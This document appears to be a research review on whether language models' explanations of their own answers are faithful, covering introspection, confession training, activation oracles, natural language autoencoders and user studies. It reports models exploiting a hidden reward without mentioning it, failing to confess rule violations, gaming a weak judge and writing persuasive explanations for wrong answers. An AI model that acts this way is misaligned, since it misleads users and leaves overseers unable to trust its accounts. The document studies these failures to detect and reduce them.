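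Reports of confidence are more useful, since users want to know when an answer is likely to be wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained 10 open models to predict whether they would answer a factual multiple-choice question correctly. On questions similar to those in training, the predictions tracked the models' actual accuracy. On other subjects, the predictions tracked how consistently a model would choose the same answer. If a model would choose the same wrong date in 98 of 100 runs, a report of high confidence would correctly describe its behaviour but would not warn the user of the mistake.

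### From naming a state to explaining an answer

A model may leave a relevant state out of its explanation even when that state is in a reportable form. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose between two options and began its reply with the one it did not prefer. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens. In 88% of cases, the model still argued for the option the researchers had chosen, and it retracted the choice only once, saying that it had no preferences. When the researchers instead began the reply with a factual error, or with a choice that contradicted another person's stated preferences, the model defended the wrong option only 3% of the time. So the model could correct a reply that someone else had started, but it rarely did so when the reply misstated its own preference.

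Other causes of a model's output are never in a form the model can report. Anthropic describes a test in which researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The information that controlled its writing was separate from the information it reported, and the report was wrong.

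Whether information becomes reportable can also depend on the question. In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude correctly used the past tense to continue a passage, but "past" appeared in the lens only when they asked when the events took place. If a user asks about the tense afterward, the model can answer correctly by rereading the text, but this would be a new analysis and not a report of what it had done.

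When the researchers removed the most active J-space directions at every position, the model almost entirely lost its ability to solve multi-step problems, but it classified sentiment about as well as before. It may therefore label the film review positive by a process that it can't put into words, and then write an explanation by some other means. Researchers can try to read such processes with outside tools, such as the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

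There is some evidence that models can report what their decisions depend on. Singh and colleagues describe a study by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different features. The models reported these weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from the questions or from what people usually care about. However, Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have stored facts about themselves during training instead of observing their decisions as they made them. In that case, a model could describe its usual criteria correctly but miss an unusual influence on a particular answer.

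## Training models to explain, and translating activations into text

Researchers have tried to fix explanations that leave out causes by training the model itself to write more faithful explanations, or by training a second model to turn the first model's activations into text.

### Rewarding mentions of what mattered

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B with pairs of prompts that were identical except for text inserted into one of them. Some insertions were random words. In one example, the word "secretly" is added to a prompt in which Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say whether Jordan wants to be helpful or to take credit. Other insertions were hints that favoured a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

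Each pair gets an influence label (whether the inserted word changed the answer) and a mention label (whether the explanation includes that word). The reward is 1 when the labels agree and 0 when they differ, so the model gets no reward for mentioning a word that didn't change the answer or for omitting one that did. Because the insertion changed the answer in half of the training pairs, a model that always or never mentions the inserted word averages a reward of only 0.5.

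In a training step, the model receives the prompt with the insertion and the answer it gave, and writes 16 explanations. Suppose the insertion changed the answer and 4 of the 16 mention it. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The training method, GRPO, compares each explanation with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

The 4 explanations that mention the insertion each have an advantage of 1.73, and the other 12 each have −0.58. The update makes explanations that mention the insertion more likely and the others less likely.

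Cheah and colleagues also used supervised training to teach the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between Qwen's replies and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words and from −0.05 to 0.59 for hints. But when these models explained their answers, they still left out influences they had learned to detect. Reinforcement learning did change the explanations. The table gives phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention, for models tested on the kind of insertion they were trained on.

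| Model and insertion | Familiar tasks, before | Familiar tasks, after | New tasks, before | New tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama, hints | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, hints | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The improvement carried over to new tasks very well for Qwen with hints, moderately for Llama with hints, and hardly at all for random words. One possible reason is that anyone who reads the prompt and the answer can see that a hint probably mattered if the model gave the answer the teacher favours. There is no such clue for a random word like "secretly".

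Training on one kind of insertion helped little with the other. The clearest transfer was in Llama, with a score of 0.178. The results table lists this score under training on hints and testing on random words, but the paper's discussion describes it as training on random words and testing on hints.

Some of the gain may also come from wording. One question asked whether "A model is smilingly doing a shoot" follows from a description of a model posing as a soccer player. The original Qwen explained that the sentence introduces the idea of smiling, but the scoring program did not count this as a mention because it searched for "smilingly". The version trained on hints used that word and got full credit. In another case, Llama got credit for repeating the inserted word while restating an answer option, without indicating that the word had changed its answer.

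### Reporting known decision weights

For most decisions, nobody knows the correct explanation. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing the decision rule themselves. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. Each decision-maker chooses the option with the higher weighted sum. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for ceiling height and 80 for quiet, and two condos differ only in these attributes. The first scores 0.9 for height and 0.3 for quiet, so its total is −54 + 24 = −30. The second scores 0.2 and 0.5, so its total is −12 + 40 = 28, and Macbeth buys it.

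The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without stating the weights. They then had the models make new choices and estimated from these which weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report their weights.

| Reported weights compared with weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Models that never learned the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
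| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The figures are correlations. For the last row, the models saw the correct weights of 50 decision-makers and had to report those of the other 50, so they could not have memorized the answers. People asked to report their own decision weights have reached about 0.80 at best.

Training on reports also helped with decisions for which the models had learned no artificial weights. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This result is more useful, because a company wants to know about the preferences a model already has. It is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the training may have taught the models to apply common sense better. Common sense can suggest how a model would choose between two breakfast cereals, but it can't help with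 random weights. Plunkett and colleagues tested only one type of decision.

### Learning from experiments on the model

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) used the results of experiments on a model as the correct explanations in training. In one task, Qwen 3 8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended in a hint such as "Hint: B". The researchers removed the hint, recorded whether the answer changed and to what, and trained a copy of Qwen to predict this. In another task, they replaced some of the model's activations with those from a different sentence. For example, they might replace the activations for "Paris" in "Paris is the capital of" with activations for "Rome". The copy had to predict whether the output would change, and what it would become.

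| Who explains Qwen | Effect of removing the hint | Effect of replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |

These are the shares of completely correct predictions. The untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the hint mattered in about half of them. This fits the finding that models rarely mention hints.

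Llama received the same training, so its lower scores suggest that Qwen had information about itself that the training examples alone did not supply. On the hint questions, Qwen's advantage may come from being able to work out what it would answer without the hint. In a third task, explainers described what kind of text activates a given direction in Llama 3.1 8B. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, did as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself (77.0 against 76.2 out of 100), and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did no better. Li and colleagues found that explainers did better the more their own activations resembled those of the model they explained. A model's advantage in explaining itself may therefore come from using the same internal representations, which closely related models share.

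Fine-tuning also changes the trained copy, so its explanations describe the model as it was before training. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations against direct experiments whenever much depends on them. They add that models that understand themselves better might also become better at deceiving people.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to give a narrower kind of report, on whether it broke its instructions. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to confess. The model lists the instructions that applied, assesses whether it followed each one, and names anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

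In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. A version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote "(12)" after an opening sentence of 11 words. In its confession, it reported that the count was wrong. Training on a single reward for everything might have taught it to hide the error, since a grader may believe the number in brackets. OpenAI compares confessions to a tip line where a model can collect a reward for turning itself in and keep the reward for the original answer.

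Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. As worded, this is a share of all cases, not of violations, so if the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess to more than a fifth of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its mistake.

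A confession can reveal that an answer broke a rule, but a biased answer often breaks no explicit instruction. A model that approves a loan partly because of the applicant's religion may sincerely report that it followed every instruction. The reward model that scores confessions also can't distinguish an honest "I complied" from a false one if it can't find a violation in the answer.

### Asking questions about activations

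The second remedy does not depend on the model's own account. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about activations. To examine a film review, they might take three activations from layer 18 of the original model and write a prompt with three placeholder tokens and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's computation, each activation v is added to the vector h at its placeholder, scaled to the same length:

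h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

The oracle then generates an answer in words. Its training data consisted of about a million examples with known answers: questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and short passages to predict from the activations of neighbouring tokens.

The main problem is that the oracle in the review example could reconstruct "the acting is fantastic" from the activations and judge the sentiment itself. Its answer would then reveal nothing about how the original model judged the review. Researchers call this text inversion, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that it makes oracles hard to evaluate.

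Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested secrets that were not in the text. They examined models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. They also tested models that had learned facts about invented people, using prompts that contained only a name. The oracles for open models gave the right fact about 14% of the time, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time.

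So oracles can read information that isn't in the text, but most of these answers were wrong. Oracles are not trained to express uncertainty, so they usually give an answer even when they have little evidence. A leading question makes this worse by suggesting a plausible answer.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two networks, both made from copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call them the verbalizer and the reconstructor:

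1. The researchers run the original model on a text and take one activation, h, from a middle or late layer.
2. They insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token's starting vector. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages describing it.
3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads this description without seeing h or the original text. It turns its vector at the last token into a guess, ĥ.
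4. The squared distance between h and ĥ is the error. The reconstructor learns to reduce it by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer receives a higher reward for a lower error.

Suppose the verbalizer writes three descriptions of the activation at "thin" in the film review, with errors of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Training makes the first description more likely and the third less likely, without any information about which description is true.

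Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

If the average error is 0.3 and guessing the mean gives an error of 1.0, the fraction is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This goal doesn't require readable English, and without preparation the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. A penalty then kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style of these summaries. When a description sounds like an account of thoughts, that style comes from Claude's summaries and isn't evidence that the content is right.

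### What the descriptions got right

The researchers tested the descriptions by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the description mentioned "rabbit", which suggested that the model had already planned the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They then had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and it produced the new rhyme in about half of the attempts.

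In another test, a user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions of its activations did mention it, and changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in them led to more odd answers. The behaviour was fragile and did not recur in the public version of the model.

Descriptions also helped researchers trace a real fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

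In a more demanding test, an AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. The model's developers had trained it on fake documents about flaws in reward models and then taught it to exploit those flaws. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause without searching the training data. However, the verbalizer was a copy of the oddly behaving model, so it had learned from the fake documents too. Some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights rather than the activation. The source may not matter to an investigator looking for the cause, but it does matter if the description is supposed to explain a particular answer.

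### Invented detail

The descriptions contain many false claims. For a text about Korean royal records, one description named a historical source that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. On average, removing a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking single claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

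People want this method to show what the model believes or intends. Unlike claims about the text, claims about beliefs and intentions can't be checked by reading the text. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so its output may include inferences that the original model never made.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the false claims in descriptions from an autoencoder for Qwen 3 8B by rewarding true statements and penalizing false ones. This worked as a short final stage, but applying it throughout training made the descriptions vague.

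### Identifying an activation without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a low reconstruction error doesn't show that a description is true, because a false description can also single out the activation. If the verbalizer wrote "the reader is disappointed" for every mixed review and for nothing else, the reconstructor could learn to produce the right activation from that phrase, even if nothing in the model represented disappointment.

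An early experiment supports this distinction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from a similar system by Chalnev identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations, so the descriptions had lost or garbled some of the information.

The editing tests go beyond reconstruction because they change what the model does. The paper accepts that they show a causal connection but proposes a weaker interpretation. An edit from "rewarded" to "penalized" may act like a new instruction in the prompt. The model would then respond the same way whether the original activation was a belief about rewards, a representation of the task or a leaning towards even numbers.

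Bazzani and Mossing tested directly whether descriptions reveal causes. Qwen answered a series of multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a language model read the description of the activation at the last square and judged whether the square had misled Qwen. The researchers checked this judgment by rerunning the question without the misleading square. The judgments became more accurate during the first 100 training steps but not after that. None of the researchers' changes to the method made them more accurate, although the changes improved most other results. For mathematics problems, descriptions became less likely to name a suitable method as training went on, even while the reconstruction improved.

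They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They also cite an experiment in which several ways of reading activations, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. If that holds generally, descriptions can help people find out what a model represents, but they can't replace the experiments that show what caused an answer.

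### Between an attention map and a self-explanation

Like an attention map, an activation description comes from outside the model and uses its internal numbers. A map reproduces those numbers exactly and leaves readers to interpret them, sometimes wrongly, whereas a description is already the verbalizer's interpretation and includes any mistakes the verbalizer made. A description covers what a vector contains, which a map leaves out, but usually for only one layer and one position. It also takes far more compute, at about 500 tokens per activation, so only a sample of the activations in a long conversation can be described.

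Like a self-explanation, a description is fluent text that can seem more certain than it is. But the verbalizer has no earlier answers to justify, and it has access to the question and answer only through what the activation contains. This separation can help even with information the model doesn't conceal. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen to guess the age or native language of a text's author, or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the gain may be limited to weaker models.

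The method does not transfer easily to BERT, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study and BERT can't generate text. A generative language model could serve as the verbalizer instead, with a learned conversion between its activations and BERT's, but Li and colleagues found that explainers did worse when their activations were dissimilar to those of the model being explained.

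### Passing the test without explaining better

Once researchers use a measure as a training reward, a high score on it is weaker evidence of good explanations, because the model may have learned to score well without explaining better. Cheah and colleagues looked for two such shortcuts. A model might copy more of the prompt to make sure it mentions the inserted word, but the overlap between prompts and explanations did not rise noticeably. It might also write less to avoid mentioning harmless words, and explanations did become shorter, especially those that mentioned no insertion. Shortening explanations this way improves the score but can remove context that a reader needs.

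The influence labels came from the models before training, so a model whose answers change as it learns is rewarded for explaining answers it may no longer give. Its score can also improve partly because its decisions have moved towards the old labels. Cheah and colleagues did not measure how much the decisions changed, and they recommend recalculating the labels at each step.

OpenAI trained a model with a weak judge to see what the model would exploit. The weak judge's scores for its answers rose, while a stronger judge rated them worse. The model's confessions became more accurate even though they were trained with the same weak judge, apparently because admitting the trick was the easiest way to earn the reward for confessions. This is encouraging for violations that the model recognizes, but gives little evidence about influences it can't detect.

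Autoencoders could encode information in the wording of their descriptions rather than in the meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them or translated them into French, and the reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning. Text inversion is harder to exclude. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same text to three versions of a model, each with a different secret word. A verbalizer trained on the original model produced three different answers, which the text alone can't explain. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders still work on lightly fine-tuned versions of a model, so such tests don't require a new autoencoder each time.

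Stronger evidence would come from testing explanations on influences that played no part in the training. For example, researchers could train a model with hints from teachers and friends, then swap the genders in job applications and measure which swaps change the trained model's decisions. They could then check whether its explanations state that gender made a difference, not just whether they mention gender. They would also have to confirm that the training did not change the decisions. For comparison, an observer who sees only the application and the decision should guess which swaps mattered. If the observer identifies them as often as the model's explanations do, the training has taught the model to write what any careful reader could have inferred.

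## What these explanations offer users, auditors and people affected by decisions

People usually read an explanation to help them make a decision. A user must decide whether to accept a model's answer, and an auditor must decide whether the model is fit for its task. Someone who was refused a loan may want to contest the decision, or change something and apply again.

### Whether explanations help users catch mistakes

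An explanation that leads people to accept more of a model's answers helps them when the model is right and harms them when it is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) measured the two cases separately in an experiment where 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a language model's help. The table shows how often their final answers were correct.

| Shown with the model's answer | Model right | Model wrong |
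|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations without links helped participants only when the model was right, while links without explanations also helped when it was wrong. However, 189 participants never clicked a link. When the model was wrong, people answered correctly more often if its explanation contradicted itself (30.3%, compared with 16.7% for consistent explanations). For example, one explanation for the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil included population figures that implied about half. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

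Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed 125 people science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong.

| Shown with the model's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
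| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest when people saw no explanation (47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9%), which contradicts their conclusion that one-sided arguments and chains of thought increase it. Their table supports the weaker conclusion that these explanations made people accept many more right answers without helping them reject wrong ones. Arguments on both sides look promising, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of 7 points could be due to chance.

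Participants also rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said it did for only 56.5% of the chains of thought but 83% of the one-sided arguments, even though a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written those arguments afterwards.

Explanations can help people find an AI's errors in some tasks. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test, with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. With explanations written by a language model, participants answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% when they saw only the AI's answer. They corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% without explanations.

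Explanations had no such benefit on visual puzzles. When 27 people saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a 1-to-5 scale. The results probably differ because a logic question is written in words, so readers can check each step of the explanation against it.

Fact-checking studies fit this account. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), the 80 crowdworkers relied too much on a model when its explanation was wrong. The explanations in *Show me the evidence* (2026) picked out the relevant parts of the evidence and described how each contributed to the verdict, and they did not make people accept more wrong advice. Users in such cases benefit from information about the question, which can be useful even if it played no part in the model's computation.

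### Explanations written for wrong answers

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, use the term adversarial helpfulness for explanations that make a wrong answer look right. They had three models argue for the second-best answer to 500 common-sense questions, and people rated how convincing that answer was from 1 to 5. GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53. The increases were much smaller for Claude (3.66 to 3.72) and GPT-3.5 (3.74 to 3.84). GPT-4's starting average was at least 0.70 below the other two, a larger gap than any of these increases, so the comparison between models is weak.

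GPT-4's explanations often presented evidence selectively or redefined the question. In one example, a sentence about two boys throwing pebbles into water follows from a longer description of the scene. GPT-4's explanation instead supported the answer "neutral" because the sentence left out details such as the boys' clothes, but those omissions don't affect whether it follows.

Arguments can have this effect even when people can answer the question themselves. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were, also on a five-point scale. An argument by GPT-4o for a wrong answer raised that answer's rating by 0.47 points in one set of questions and 0.45 in the other. Arguments for right answers lowered those answers' ratings by 0.26 and 0.44 points, perhaps because people start to doubt something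 obvious when someone argues for it.

When people saw arguments for and against each answer, the gap between right and wrong answers shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0 in one set and from 1.9 to 1.5 in the other. This is a reason for caution about the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues recommend, which may help people who can't solve a problem but confuse those who already know the answer.

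In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 people rated their trust in answers to exam questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Every answer, right or wrong, came with an explanation written by a language model. When participants said they had relied on the explanation, their average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, it was 5.76 and 4.47. People who relied on the explanations therefore trusted right and wrong answers about equally, but the study can't show that explanations made wrong answers more convincing, because everyone saw them. The researchers also removed the explanations that sounded least trustworthy, and a model's ordinary mistakes may come with less convincing explanations than those tested.

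In all three studies, researchers told a model which answer to defend. A model that explains an answer it has already written is in a similar position, but it can still express doubt. Ajwani and colleagues forbade this in their prompt for the common-sense questions.

### Highlighted words and heat maps

Heat maps have rarely helped people catch errors, but they also seem less persuasive than text. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiments closest to the film-review example, which involved 1,626 people and three tasks. In one, people judged the sentiment of beer reviews with help from a classifier built on RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT. The classifier alone was right 84% of the time. People who saw its label and confidence reached 89%, and people who also saw the words that LIME ranked highest reached 88%. When the classifier was wrong,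 the highlighted words made people less accurate on beer reviews but about 5 points more accurate on book reviews.

*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) tested an attribution method that highlights words according to their attention weights. The weights came from XLNet, a transformer trained to sort medical articles by type of study. Five medical experts each classified 200 articles and rated how much the highlights helped. Their average ratings were mostly between 1.6 and 2.6 out of 5, while they rated the classifier's predicted probability above 4 on average. The experts preferred coloured backgrounds to bars under the words, although bars show the weights more precisely.

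The highlights were made by averaging the attention heads of the last layer, where weights are a poor guide to the input words, so a better map might have scored higher. The ratings also don't show whether the highlights helped anyone classify an article correctly. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) measured how accurately people predicted whether a model that answers questions about images would be right. Their accuracy was 57.18% without attention maps and 56.87% with them.

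Users tend to prefer written explanations to highlighted words. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 people compared highlighted words with texts in which a language model explained why a review might be fake. They found the texts easier to understand, more trustworthy and more persuasive. But the researchers had designed the prompts around the cues that people use to judge reviews, which was bound to make the texts plausible, so a preference for them is not evidence that they describe the classifier.

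### What developers and auditors can use

An auditor would like a developer to report how faithful a model's explanations are, but Anthropic had no suitable test of this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Even with a test, a single score would be hard to interpret because results vary so much between tests and tasks. The score would also have to match the product in use. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model in two configurations with different safeguards.

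A more useful report would show which facts a model's explanations handle badly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures this with relative risk:

relative risk = P(misleading | feature changed) / P(misleading | feature unchanged)

When models predicted income, their explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead all five observers when two people had different levels of education as when they had the same level. For example, if the rate were 7% for the same level of education, it would be about 10% for different levels. The relative risk was about 1.25 for occupation and about 1.0 for sex, race and age. The researchers conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts, and they found little sign of models hiding social bias. However, a relative risk near 1.0 doesn't rule out biases as small as those that Arcuschin and colleagues found in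 hiring and lending.

An auditor can test each claim in a self-explanation by changing the relevant fact in an application and checking whether the decision changes. Facts that the explanation leaves out need the same test. An attention map can suggest which words to change, but low attention to gender words does not show that a classifier ignores them. Pruthi and colleagues trained a classifier to use such words while giving them almost no attention.

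Herrewijnen and colleagues think self-explanations can help with auditing, debugging and holding developers to account. But they consider these explanations insufficient for systems that make high-stakes decisions on their own, unless there is also monitoring and stronger guarantees of reliability.

### Explaining a loan refusal

European law gives people a right to an explanation when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment.

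The Court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. An affected person can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, including the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Anyone relying on Article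 86 should therefore check the amended text.

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to a woman who earns €2,400 a month, owes €14,000 and started her job five months ago. If the model is an encoder, the bank could send her an attention map that highlights "owes" and "five months". The map would not show whether either fact counted against her, or how much less she would have had to owe to get the loan. It would probably fail the Court's test, much as a formula would, because she could not work out from it how the bank had used her data.

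A language model could write that her debts were too high for her income. This is concise and intelligible, but the Court also requires an explanation to give the principles *actually* applied, so faithfulness is part of the legal standard. If the refusal depended on her short time in the job, the explanation would be false even though it is easy to understand.

The bank could meet the standard better by testing changes. It might find that the model still refuses the loan if her debts are €10,000 but approves it if they are €9,000, and tell her so. A self-explanation can suggest which facts to change, but the bank has to test each change and look for the smallest one that works, because telling her that she would have got the loan with no debts could be true but of little use.

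Even when the bank tests a change, the test covers only the facts that the bank thought to vary. If an employee made the final decision, only the bank can explain what role the model's output played in it.

### Judging explanations by their use

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by whether they help people make and act on informed decisions. For example, a doctor could ask a language model for the evidence for and against several diagnoses and then decide alone. These explanations are arguments that the doctor can check against the patient's records without knowing how the model produced them.

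In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that written reasoning should not count as an explanation of the model without further verification. Herrewijnen and colleagues come close to this view when they write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". That claim is hard to reconcile with their advice to treat self-explanations as arguments, since the doctor can safely act on a good argument even if it had no influence on the model.

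Whether faithfulness matters depends on what the reader will do with the explanation. A doctor needs to know what is wrong with a patient, and an explanation can help with that even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. But someone who is refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model responded to. If the explanation is unfaithful, she may spend a year paying off debts that had no effect on the decision.

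Many users don't distinguish between arguments for an answer and an account of how the model reached it. In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, nine participants thought ChatGPT's replies described at least partly faithfully how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea. A service that shows self-explanations could therefore label them as arguments for the answer, and reserve the word "explanation" for statements that have been tested on the model.
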